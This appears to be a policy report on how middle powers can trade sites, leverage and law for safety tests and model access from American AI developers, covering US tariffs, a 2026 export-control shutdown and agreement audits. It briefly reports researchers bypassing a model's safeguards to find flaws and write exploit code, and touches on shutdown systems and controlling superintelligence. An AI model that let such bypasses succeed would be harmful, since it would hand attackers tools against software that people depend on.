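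Governments can also limit non-compete clauses, which stop employees from joining a competitor for a time. Google DeepMind has reportedly held some British staff to clauses lasting up to a year. California refuses to enforce nearly all such clauses, and Ontario banned most of them in 2021. The British government has consulted on limiting them. A ban would help new companies hire from Google, but ministers couldn't sensibly trade a law covering every employer for one company's promise on safety. They could at least make the clauses unenforceable against anyone who leaves to work for AISI.

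### What researchers themselves demand

Researchers' threats to leave a company are more credible than a government's threat to make them leave. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, some resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. In 2023 OpenAI employees' threat to resign helped bring Sam Altman back within days.

DeepMind's founders may have obtained more from the company's 2014 sale to Google than the British government did. They reportedly made Google agree to set up an ethics board and to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use, but nobody outside the company could enforce these terms. In 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees asked Google, without success, to drop its military contracts. They did not threaten to resign, so Google had little reason to agree. In 2025 it removed its public pledge not to build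 AI for weapons.

The pressure can also be about safety. According to Constantin, an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, saying that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later urged developers to slow the pace of improvement. Amodei may have intended to say this anyway.

Governments can strengthen such pressure at little expense by protecting whistleblowers. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The UK could ensure that its own law protects a DeepMind researcher who tells AISI about a skipped safety test. Google could still move the project, but the next team might also speak out.

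### Britain's attempt to attract Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. British officials then reportedly prepared proposals to attract the company, ranging from a bigger London office to a second stock-market listing in London. In April Anthropic announced a London office with room for 800 people, about four times its staff in the city at the time.

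The government's offer may have made little difference, because London already had what Anthropic wanted most, a large pool of researchers to recruit, many of them at DeepMind. Anthropic appears to have agreed to no new safety terms in connection with the office. In September, the White House asked Anthropic to withhold its new model from AISI until American agencies had tested it, and the company complied despite its growing British workforce.

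An official negotiating a developer's next expansion could ask it to put part of its safety-testing team in London and let AISI work alongside that team. The developer would gain easier access to AISI's specialists, and British employment law would protect the staff most likely to know when a test had gone badly.

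## Preparing for US retaliation and loss of access

The US government can prevent a middle power and an American developer from carrying out a bargain, even if they agree on every term. It can punish the country, usually with tariffs, or stop the company from delivering what it promised. The second happened in September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI withheld new models from AISI at the White House's request.

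An official should include both risks in any estimate. In the earlier data-centre example, the government spent £15 million on a grid connection and got tests worth £60 million to it, a gain of £45 million. If there is a 20 percent chance that Washington blocks the tests after the government has paid for the connection, the tests are worth £48 million on average. If there is also a 5 percent chance of tariffs that cost the country £400 million, the expected cost of retaliation is £20 million, and the gain falls to £13 million. With a 40 percent chance of a block, the gain is only £1 million.

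### How the US punishes digital rules

President Trump used to threaten tariffs under an emergency powers law, which let him act within days. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that this law didn't authorise tariffs. His administration then turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 to pursue many of the same aims, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigations* (2026). The procedure, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *USTR Launches Broad Section 301 Investigations* (2026) describes, runs roughly like this:

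1. The US Trade Representative (USTR) opens an investigation, either on its own initiative or because a company has asked for one.
2. It consults the foreign government.
3. It decides whether the foreign policy is "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burdens American commerce.
4. If so, it can impose tariffs, fees or other restrictions on goods or services.

US retaliatory tariffs can fall on industries outside the dispute. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on French wine because France taxes American technology companies. A trade consultant quoted in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026) considers this the most damaging feature of Section 301, because it harms exporters that have nothing to do with the technology dispute.

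Section 301 is slower than the emergency law. In March 2026 USTR began investigating industrial overcapacity in sixteen economies, including the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. In November, USTR (2026) found against fourteen of them and proposed penalties. A country under investigation therefore usually has some months to negotiate or prepare its exporters.

### Which rules changed and which survived

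| Date | US pressure | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Letter objecting to the draft Code of Practice | EU AI Act | Duties on general-purpose models survived; some other deadlines moved |
| June 2025 | Trump broke off trade talks | Canada's digital services tax | Canada dropped it two days later |
| November 2025 | Trade deal | South Korea's digital rules | Seoul promised not to discriminate against American companies |
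| December 2025 | Visa bans on five Europeans | EU Digital Services Act | Still in force |
| June 2026 | Threat of a 100% tariff on wine | France's digital services tax | Still in force a month later |
| July 2026 | Threat of a Section 301 case and tariffs | EU Digital Markets Act | Still in force |

Canada gave way fastest. Its tax would have taken 3 percent of large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. Trump ended trade talks on 27 June, and Canada withdrew the tax on 29 June. The tax was expected to raise about C$1.4 billion a year, while Canada sold the United States more than C$500 billion of goods a year. A 1 percent tariff on those goods would have raised over three times as much as the tax.

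Canada gave up the tax and got little in return beyond resumed talks. It had not secured a written commitment on tariffs, and on 1 August the United States raised its tariff on many Canadian goods from 25 to 35 percent.

US pressure has had less effect on the EU's laws. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the US, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had helped create the Digital Services Act. A month later the Commission used that law to open its investigation into Grok. On 23 July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, which sets competition rules for the largest platforms, for favouring its own services in search results and restricting app developers.

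American lawmakers had already asked for a Section 301 case against both laws, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*. The day after the fine, Trump said he would open one immediately, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). The AI Office still sent its first requests to developers a month later.

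One reason for the difference is that Canada's government could abandon its tax with an announcement, before anyone had paid it. The Commission can't repeal an EU law unless the European Parliament and most member states agree. The EU also buys enough from the United States to make a trade war expensive for both sides.

The AI Act is a mixed case. The EU published the Code of Practice despite the American letter and began enforcing the duties on general-purpose models on schedule, but it postponed duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications. European companies, including Mistral, had also asked for a delay, so the postponement can't be attributed to American pressure alone. Pressure can also make officials more cautious about enforcing a law that remains in force, which is much harder to observe than a postponement.

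South Korea's trade deal promises that American companies will not face discrimination in digital services policy, according to ITIF's *Administration Should Do the Same for Digital Protectionism* (2026), a think-tank paper that favours retaliation. This concession could matter for AI safety because a Korean law on frontier models would apply mainly to American companies, which make most of them. Korean officials should expect Washington to cite the promise against such a law.

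### The position in late 2026

By December 2026 the EU's main digital laws were still in force, and the US was still threatening tariffs. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) reports that Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative (USTR), said in April that Washington was discussing the Digital Markets Act with the Commission "really for the first time ever". A Section 301 case can cover digital policy, although USTR's November findings concerned factories rather than digital rules. The case that USTR opened against Brazil in July 2025 included digital trade, according to Bhatti's *USTR Launches Brazil 301 Investigation*. It led to penalties, which USTR was proposing to modify by November 2026.

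Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections and will take control in January 2027, but a middle power shouldn't plan on the threat of US retaliation disappearing then. Democrats will be able to hold hearings and demand documents, which might reveal how the administration decides which foreigners can use a model. They will struggle to take away the president's tariff powers, because he can veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Many Democrats also dislike foreign digital taxes, and the Biden administration began a formal trade dispute over Canada's in August 2024.

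### The June 2026 directive, step by step

Tariffs punish the country. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could also stop the company from delivering.

1. On 2 June, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, for finding and fixing weaknesses in important software (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). The countries included India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model to India*.
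2. On 9 June, it released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners.
3. On 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, even its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)).
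4. On 26 June, a second letter let "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. It covered more than 100 companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). All were in the United States, though their foreign employees could use the model too.
5. On 30 June, the department lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

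A report by Amazon researchers triggered the order. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws, and in one case it also wrote code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If so, the order did little to keep a dangerous ability from foreigners. Anthropic has an interest in saying this, but CAISI, the American government's testing body, agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

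American institutions regained access to Mythos 5 first, and being an Anthropic partner did not give allies priority with the US government. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for foreign partners on the day the controls ended, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had to wait until September.

The order also stretched the law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was generally not an export. The department nonetheless treated access to a running model as an export, and it relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia to restrict users everywhere. An American customer with staff in Canada sued, but the government lifted the controls within three weeks. Even a strong lawsuit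 does little to help a foreign ministry that needs a model the same week.

### What Washington got from Anthropic

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the US government and cooperate on procedures for future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that he kept the right to restore the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised expanded access before release, staff to work alongside government testers, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks and computing power for government research.

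Not all of this was new, since Anthropic had worked with American testers for nearly two years. But its home government obtained a wide set of safety terms in under three weeks by making the company's best product unsellable. No middle power can impose a loss that large. These promises do show what Anthropic considers feasible, though, and another government can ask for the same notices and test access at little extra cost to the company.

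### What a company's access guarantee is now worth

Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers had no warning and usually no claim under their contracts, because the company was obeying the law. President Macron said European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight.

A developer's guarantee of access protects a country only against the developer's own decisions. Developers want customers, so they seldom have a reason to cut off a friendly country. In a hypothetical case, there might be a 2 percent chance each year that a company would withdraw its best model for commercial reasons, and a 20 percent chance that Washington would force it to. Even a guarantee made in good faith would remove only the 2 percent risk.

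The remaining risk is also highest when access matters most. The government acted because it thought the newest models were unusually good at hacking, which is also why foreign banks and power companies wanted them for defence. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. A country should therefore value guaranteed access to models for ordinary office work much more than guaranteed access to the newest cyber model.

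A promise from Washington would cover the bigger risk, but it might not last. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a framework that gave eighteen close allies preferential access to advanced AI technology. The Trump administration cancelled it in May, before its main rules took effect. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI to satellite navigation. Europe built its own Galileo system partly because it feared the United States could deny its allies GPS in a crisis, and no assurance could entirely remove that fear.

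The American framework for reviewing new models was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A minister who signs an access or testing agreement may therefore not know whether the company is free to honour it.

### American reach over data centres abroad

Hosting the computers at home only partly protects a country from losing access. International law lets a state regulate both what happens on its territory and what its citizens and companies do abroad. A data centre in Frankfurt run by an American company is therefore subject to both German and American law. If the two conflict, the outcome depends on which government can impose the larger penalty on the company.

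*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) estimates how common this is, using public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, worth about $360 billion. It identifies the projects' operators where possible.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies | 18% | 48% | 56% |
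| Chinese companies | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Other companies from the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | Almost none | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects in this sample but account for at least 48 percent of the investment, and as much as 84 percent if every unidentified operator is American. The researchers searched for "sovereign compute" projects, which probably favours sites that governments built for independence. They also stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before many of the largest AI projects.

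A local operator removes only part of the risk. If Nscale, a British company, ran Anthropic's model in Essex, the US government couldn't easily give orders to Nscale, but it could still order Anthropic to withdraw the model. The June order covered transfers within a foreign country as well as exports from the United States. A government needs both a local operator and a model whose weights it already holds for any service that must keep running.

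Forethought is more optimistic. It suggests that middle powers build secure data centres for developers in return for guaranteed access, which would also strengthen the developers' position with their own government. The US government could then hesitate to order a cutoff, because that would leave an American company paying for idle chips. But the host could still be denied the next model, even if it kept the buildings and chips.

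### Threatening to withhold chip-making equipment

Middle powers control several things that American AI companies can't do without. The Netherlands has ASML, whose best chip-printing machines use mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. Japan supplies chipmaking chemicals and equipment. Two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean, and Taiwan's TSMC does close to 90 percent of the advanced packaging that AI chips need, according to Akimitsu.

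A country that controls a supply chokepoint can win concessions from the United States. In October 2025 China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks the United States agreed to reduce some tariffs and suspend a new export rule, and China suspended its controls in return.

The middle powers are in a weaker position than China. South Korea and Taiwan could stop production of new AI chips within months by halting supplies of memory or packaging, but both depend on American military protection. The Netherlands is less exposed, but existing factories would keep working without new ASML machines, so the damage would take years to build up. ASML also makes the light sources for its best machines in California, so Washington could easily retaliate. An open threat by any of these countries to cut off the United States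 is therefore hard to believe, except perhaps in response to something far worse than the June order.

These countries can more plausibly use the same lever as an offer. Washington has repeatedly asked the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China, and they have lost business by agreeing. Next time, they could ask in return for a written exemption from orders like the one in June. Winter-Levy and colleagues consider supply-chain leverage valuable in almost all of their four scenarios for middle powers. But Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that companies eventually find ways around any single point of control.

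### Using the EU's anti-coercion instrument

In 2023 the EU gave itself the legal power to retaliate when a foreign country uses trade or investment measures to force the EU or a member state to change a policy. It can impose tariffs or restrict services, investment and public contracts. The Commission has about four months to examine a case. A qualified majority of member states, usually fifteen countries with 65 percent of the EU's population, must then agree that coercion has taken place, and the EU must try to negotiate before it retaliates.

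This suits a slow dispute, such as a Section 301 case over the Digital Markets Act. It wouldn't have helped in June, when the episode was over in nineteen days. The June order probably didn't meet the definition either, because Washington wasn't asking Europe to change anything.

Using the instrument would be expensive, because restricting American cloud services would hurt the European firms that run on them and Washington could retaliate again. The threat to use it is believable in response to large tariffs, which would already be costing Europe a lot, but much less believable in a dispute over a single AI model. The threat may have had some effect in January 2026. Trump had threatened tariffs on eight European countries over Greenland, several leaders called for the EU to use the instrument, and he dropped the tariff plan within days. Falling markets and talks within NATO may have mattered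 more.

### Switching to Chinese or open-weight models

A government can prepare a substitute by downloading an open model's weights, after which no foreign order can switch the model off. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* calls this one of the attractions of open models. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* expects the June order to push some countries towards Chinese systems. Washington doesn't want that, so the possibility gives other countries some leverage even if they never threaten to switch.

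The best open models are large, but a ministry could easily afford the hardware to run them. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fit on ten of Nvidia's H200 chips. Serving many users at once would require more chips.

The main drawback is performance. Kimi K3 did much worse than the best American models in AISI's simulated network attack, so a security team that relied on it would have a weaker tool. Woodward and Rogoyski add that Beijing could stop its companies from releasing future models, for instance if somebody used one to attack Chinese targets. A government can keep the version it has, but that version will fall behind. Mistral's Large 4 carries less political risk for Europeans, and a country can keep both models. A working substitute is the most credible of these counter-levers because the country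 would lose little except some quality by using it.

### Acting together

Joint action could make any of these threats more credible. Canada faced Trump alone in June 2025, and a tariff on Canadian goods cost the EU nothing. If several governments had agreed beforehand to respond together, the US government would have had to consider losing business in all of them.

Washington can weaken the group by offering each member a separate deal. A country whose carmakers face a 25 percent tariff has a strong reason to leave in return for an exemption. Members could reduce that incentive by agreeing to share the cost of retaliation, for example through a fund that compensates exporters in whichever country the United States hits first. Without such an agreement, a joint declaration isn't much of a threat.

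A smaller commitment is easier to believe. Several governments could agree not to use a developer's model in sensitive public services until a shared institute has tested it. If the White House blocks the tests, the developer loses those contracts and has a reason to lobby on the governments' behalf.

### A preparation checklist

1. Choose terms that Washington also wants. The US government already asks developers for early testing, notice of serious jailbreaks and reports of malicious use. Ask for copies of the same reports and for tests that start once American agencies have finished but before the model goes on sale. A demand that the company give foreign testers priority is more likely to provoke a block.

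2. Rest the terms on general law. Set thresholds by computing power or capability, so that they also catch Chinese developers and Mistral, and avoid revenue thresholds that only American companies meet. This answers the charge of discrimination, though USTR could still call the law unreasonable. A statute is also harder than a ministerial promise to give away in a hurried trade negotiation.

3. Identify the exporters at risk before announcing anything. Ask the trade ministry which industries the United States would probably target, and decide whether to compensate them.

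4. Decide in advance what to concede and what to demand for it. Get the American side of the bargain in writing before withdrawing a rule.

5. Pay the developer only for what it delivers. If Washington blocks the tests, the government should be able to hold back the next payment or the next stage of a power connection.

6. Ask the company for promises it can keep under an American order. It can undertake to tell customers at once, apply for a licence the same day, keep its previous model running and refund unused fees.

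7. Keep a substitute model ready. List the services that can't stop for three weeks, install an open-weight model on computers under local control, and practise switching to it at least once a year. Suppose this costs £4 million a year and would save £25 million in an interruption like the one in June. It pays for itself if the chance of such an interruption is above 16 percent a year, and it strengthens the government's hand in every negotiation before then.

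## Choosing between safety terms, guaranteed access and investment

A government often has one good site to offer a developer and several ministries that want something in return. The energy ministry wants jobs, the digital ministry wants the newest models for the country's firms, and the officials who work on AI risk want tests before release. Suppose a developer would gain €50 million by choosing this site over the next-best one. If it has already promised jobs that will cost €35 million, it will refuse tests that cost another €20 million, even though it would have accepted the tests alone.

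### Which aims compete and which fit together

Offering a cheap site without conditions is the worst case for safety, because the developer gets what it wants before the government asks for safety tests. Access guarantees can also make testing harder. If a developer promises to launch each model in Britain on the same day as in the United States, British testers can examine it before release only if they start before the American launch.

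Early testing and early access are easier to combine. An institute that tests a model before release learns what the model can do while few others have it. If the agreement lets the institute share its findings, banks and power companies can fix weaknesses before criminals start looking for them.

Good security can also serve both safety and access. Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that foreign firms and agencies would have to meet shared security standards to get models as restricted as Mythos. A country that can keep such models secure therefore has a better case for receiving them.

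### Leicht's case against bargaining for safety

Leicht thinks middle powers should stop trying to influence how American companies build AI. His argument, which he addressed to safety advocates and their funders in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), has three premises.

Leicht's first argument is that foreign rules can no longer constrain American developers. He thinks a law like the GDPR works when mid-level officials negotiate it quietly and companies adapt before opposition forms, and that AI is now too prominent for this. If an EU rule became a serious burden, a developer could ask Washington for help, and Leicht doubts that even a Democratic administration would want Europe regulating American AI companies. He accepts that the EU's Code of Practice implements its safety duties well, but is unsure that it adds much to California's SB 53.

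Events since August count against part of this. The AI Office has begun to enforce the AI Act and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to Mätzler. Public attention seems to have helped, because Cornelißen reports that the Commission gave its September warning about recalls in reply to a journalist's question about OpenAI's agents. The power to recall a model also goes well beyond anything in SB 53.

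But Leicht predicted that enforcement would fail once it became burdensome, and answering questions isn't very burdensome. A Commission order for a safeguard that delays an important model would be a better test of that prediction.

His second premise is that trying to constrain American developers makes safety advocates less credible. In the United States, opponents accuse them of importing European regulation. In middle powers, the advocates seem to want their country to use scarce leverage on a benefit for the whole world. Oladimeji replies that national and global interests are "not separable". A Nigerian policymaker who understands how people could misuse AI can protect Nigerians better and contribute more to international negotiations.

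This is a good answer when the same work serves both interests, but it doesn't help with Leicht's harder case, in which a country gives up jobs or risks tariffs to make a model safer for everyone. The political evidence is mixed. Lawfare finds that the G7 group of rich democracies now emphasises safety less and prosperity more, which supports Leicht. Yet in September 2026, 22 leaders and ministers demanded mandatory testing before release, so the idea is still respectable in middle powers.

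Leicht also argues that advocates would achieve more by working on deployment and resilience, meaning how a country uses AI and withstands its harms. He expects criminals to target rich countries whose governments have prepared badly. If these countries also lose many jobs to AI, they might become desperate enough to start conflicts or try to halt AI development by cutting off chip supplies.

Resilience work is valuable, but much of it depends on information from developers. A hospital can prepare for a new kind of cyberattack only if somebody has tested the model and warned the hospital. Many safety advocates also worry about AI that nobody can control, and better hospital security would do little against that. Leicht's point about limited money and staff applies mainly to charities, since a government that already has testers or a law gains nothing by not using them.

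An official can still use his argument to choose among safety terms. Incident reports, secure test environments and early warnings about hacking abilities protect a country's own citizens, so they are easier to defend at home than terms with purely global benefits.

### Combining to stop dangerous development

Two safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, want middle powers to attempt what Leicht considers unrealistic. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty wouldn't need the United States or China to join at first.

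Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If a country pursued forbidden research, members would jointly impose sanctions, then embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. The EU, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia have roughly 30 percent of the GDP but only about 9 percent of the population, so the treaty would probably need India or several other populous countries to join.

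Leicht praises the paper's honesty about how much pressure would be necessary, but calls the plan "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps". Each member could gain a lot by leaving and making its own deal with Washington. Conjecture and ControlAI answer that siding with a superpower is also a gamble, because the ally has to hope that the superpower can control superintelligence and will then respect the ally's independence. They concede that even economic isolation may not stop a superpower that believes it is close to winning. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats the United States and China as essential members, which avoids this problem but means that middle powers can't start without them.

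### Securing access first

Forethought proposes that middle powers secure access now and limits on superintelligence later. Besides building data centres, they could invest in developers that sell shares to the public, in return for access guarantees. Later they would demand that any American superintelligence refuse to help the United States crush them.

Forethought admits that such a limit would bind the US government only if it could never retrain, replace or switch off the system, which would mean permanently handing military and political power to AI. Timing is also a problem, because middle powers lose leverage as the United States pulls ahead. Forethought therefore wants them to press for smaller concessions throughout, such as seeing the written rules for how powerful models in the US government should behave.

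In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) see adoption as the race that middle powers can win, because these countries have working industries and bureaucracies that can put AI to use. On this view, access is the main thing to bargain for.

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht suggested that a country could provide about a gigawatt of data-centre capacity within one to two years in exchange for the developer's promise to give the country's market the same access as the American one. The agreement would be with the developer, which would then have a reason to lobby Washington against restrictions. Leicht knew of no such deal yet. A gigawatt is about twelve times what all 31,000 chips of Stargate UK would have needed, so a host with one ordinary site would probably get little in return.

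Reed (2026) dates the interview to 19 June 2026, a week after the US government restricted Anthropic's models. Leicht argued that the shutdown of Fable wouldn't have broken such a promise, because Americans had lost the model too. But this was partly luck, since Anthropic might have kept serving Americans if it had been able to check users' nationality. The guarantee would then have failed just when a foreign customer needed it.

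### Building a joint developer

A group of middle powers could instead build its own frontier model. Leicht estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years and require about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, whereas Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000. In his proposal, members would pay their full contributions on the first day, with no way to withdraw them, and then leave the work to a company run like an American developer. The group would ideally include the EU, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan.

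The members could afford the sum, which is less than what five American technology companies together planned to invest in 2026 alone. But Leicht doesn't expect them to spend it, and he would prefer to try exchanging data centres for access first. He said in June that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the price, and those six months have nearly passed.

The project would initially need American chips and probably American coding agents. To get them, the members would have to use their leverage over chip-making equipment and memory, and they couldn't then use that leverage to get safety terms from American developers. They would gain direct control over one developer's safety decisions but add another competitor to the race.

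Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* recommends a less ambitious shared model, open to everyone and one or two steps behind the frontier. It would keep the market competitive and give its members a fallback. Leicht objects that staying only a few months behind costs almost as much as leading, unless the project can learn from the leaders' models, which may become harder to obtain. Washington would also dislike a project that gave the whole world every dangerous ability a few months after the leaders developed it.

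### Dependence as the price of access

Caffarra thinks trading industrial data and sites for access would leave Europe with less leverage. To be useful in a factory, a model needs the factory's designs, prices, contracts and correspondence. Once the factory's systems depend on that model, switching becomes difficult and the developer can demand a larger share of the profits. Caffarra doubts that any contract can prevent this over many years. She compares the risk to Europe's experience with search engines and app stores, whose owners promised fair terms to businesses that later had no alternative.

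She argues that the obsolescing bargain works in reverse here, because the host country's own industry is locked in instead of the foreign investor. Her argument is most convincing when a company relies on a single supplier. A manufacturer that controls its own data and regularly runs a second model can still switch suppliers.

Leicht acknowledges in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that his approach means "deeply entrenched technological dependence" on the United States. He thinks the alternative is worse, because firms that have to use inferior domestic AI would become less competitive and need more and more protection. He and Caffarra disagree mainly about how good the substitutes will be. Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that access to the best models will become scarce and selective, while Caffarra points to open-weight models that have narrowed the gap.

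### Carnegie's four scenarios

Winter-Levy and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment base their four scenarios on the speed of frontier progress and the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large. More computing power keeps producing better models, developers stop others from copying them, and Washington restricts who can use them. The names of the other three scenarios suggest which of the remaining combinations each one fits. The last column applies each scenario to the choice between safety, access and investment.

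| Scenario | Progress | Gap | What to use leverage for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Access, backed by something the United States needs, with testing attached |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Early warnings and incident reports, while firms adopt whichever models suit them |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Security standards that qualify the country for better access |
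| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Safety terms and investment, since access is easy to buy |

A safety term also achieves more when the gap is large, because a few companies then have the most dangerous models and agreements with them cover most of the risk. If the gap is small, a criminal can use a similar model from a developer that signed nothing, so a government would do better with rules for every seller and stronger defences at home.

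Progress in late 2026 is fast, but how much it matters to lag behind the best model depends on the task. A tax office can draft letters with a model about three months behind the best, as Kimi K3 was in AISI's simulated attack. In cyber defence, as Leicht points out, no fixed level of capability is enough, because the defender has to keep up with the attacker's model. One country can therefore be in Transform or Die for office work and in Chokepoint World for cyber defence. It should reserve its leverage for access to the models it needs for cyber defence and buy others on the open market.

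### A worked order of requests

Suppose a government has the site from the start of this section, a respected testing institute and no AI statute. The site is worth €50 million more to the developer than the next-best one. Testing would cost the developer €30 million, but the institute's help is worth €10 million more than other testers' help, so the net cost is €20 million. These figures are invented.

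| Request | Net cost to the developer | Value to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports within 72 hours and security inspections | €4 million | €15 million |
| Fifteen working days of tests and a written reply | €20 million | €60 million |
| The same launch dates and terms as American commercial customers | €6 million | €10 million |
| A training centre and 400 jobs | €35 million | €40 million |
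| No release until the developer has fixed serious problems | €80 million | €150 million |

The first three requests cost the developer €30 million and bring the government €85 million. If the government asked for the jobs instead of the tests, the package would cost the developer €45 million and bring the government only €65 million. The developer would refuse a package with both the tests and the jobs, because it would cost €55 million. Holding back releases would be worth the most to the government, but it would cost the developer more than it gains from this site.

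The government could proceed in this order:

1. Settle the priorities among ministries before talks begin, so that nobody promises the site in return for jobs.
2. Ask for the tests, and offer the site and the institute's help together. Schedule the tests before the worldwide launch, so they don't conflict with a promise of equal launch dates.
3. Add the incident reports and inspections, which cost the developer little.
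4. Ask for equal launch dates and terms. If the developer resists, give this up first, because it is worth the least and Washington could override it anyway.
5. Use part of the remaining €20 million for a smaller number of jobs. The developer will want to keep some of it.
6. Ask the developer to fix serious problems before release when it next needs more power, if the expansion is valuable enough to it. Meanwhile, draft a law that requires incident reports from every developer, including those that don't want a site.

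The choice would be harder in Chokepoint World. Suppose equal access became worth €70 million to the government and cost the developer €25 million, because American customers wanted all of its capacity. The first three requests would then cost the developer €49 million, leaving it almost no reason to agree, so the government would have to drop either access or tests. Access would be the more valuable of the two if the promise were sure to hold, but if Washington would override it half the time, access would be worth only €35 million and the government should keep the tests.

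## Checking what a signed agreement obtained

An official who has persuaded a developer to accept tests still has to get that promise written into the final agreement. Governments usually record these bargains in a memorandum of understanding, a signed statement of shared intentions that normally has no legal force. By March 2026 the UK had signed one with each of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Cohere and Anthropic, according to a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

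An audit of an agreement should start from the signed text, because the announcement can promise more. When Anthropic signed a memorandum with Australia in April 2026, it announced that it would take part in joint safety and security evaluations with Australia's AI Safety Institute. The text published by the Australian Government (2026) refers only to "technical exchanges and collaborations".

### Six questions for any agreement

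1. Is it binding? Read the last paragraph first. A contract normally names the law that governs it, whereas most memoranda end with a sentence that rules out legal effect.

2. Who must do what, by when? Underline the verbs. A company that "will provide" something has made a promise. One that "may" do something, or "will explore" it, can do almost nothing and still keep its word.

3. Does it exceed baseline duties? Compare each clause with what the developer was already doing on the day before it signed.

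4. Can anyone outside verify it? A company's description of its own work isn't enough. In September 2026 OpenAI told two members of Congress that it was building automated shutdown systems, but it didn't give them the logs from July's break-in, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

5. What happens on breach? Look for a payment that stops, a benefit that ends or a failure that somebody has to publish.

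6. What did the government give? Count what lies outside the text too, such as a minister's endorsement, introductions to departments or a grant under a separate contract.

### The UK's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. None sets a penalty or requires anyone to publish results. They differ mainly in the verbs they use.

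The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) contains one unhedged promise, that Anthropic and DSIT, the UK's technology department, "will continue their research collaboration" through AISI. That collaboration already existed, so the promise adds little to what the UK had before. The two sides are also "collaborating to explore" how AI could help people find government information online. They intend only to explore the other items, which cover science, supply chains, start-ups and data on how people use Claude.

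The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) introduces every specific activity with the word "may", so OpenAI could have kept to the agreement without doing any of them. The safety work "may include expanding the existing partnership" with AISI, for example through a new programme for sharing technical information. The infrastructure work "may include exploring" a role for OpenAI in AI Growth Zones.

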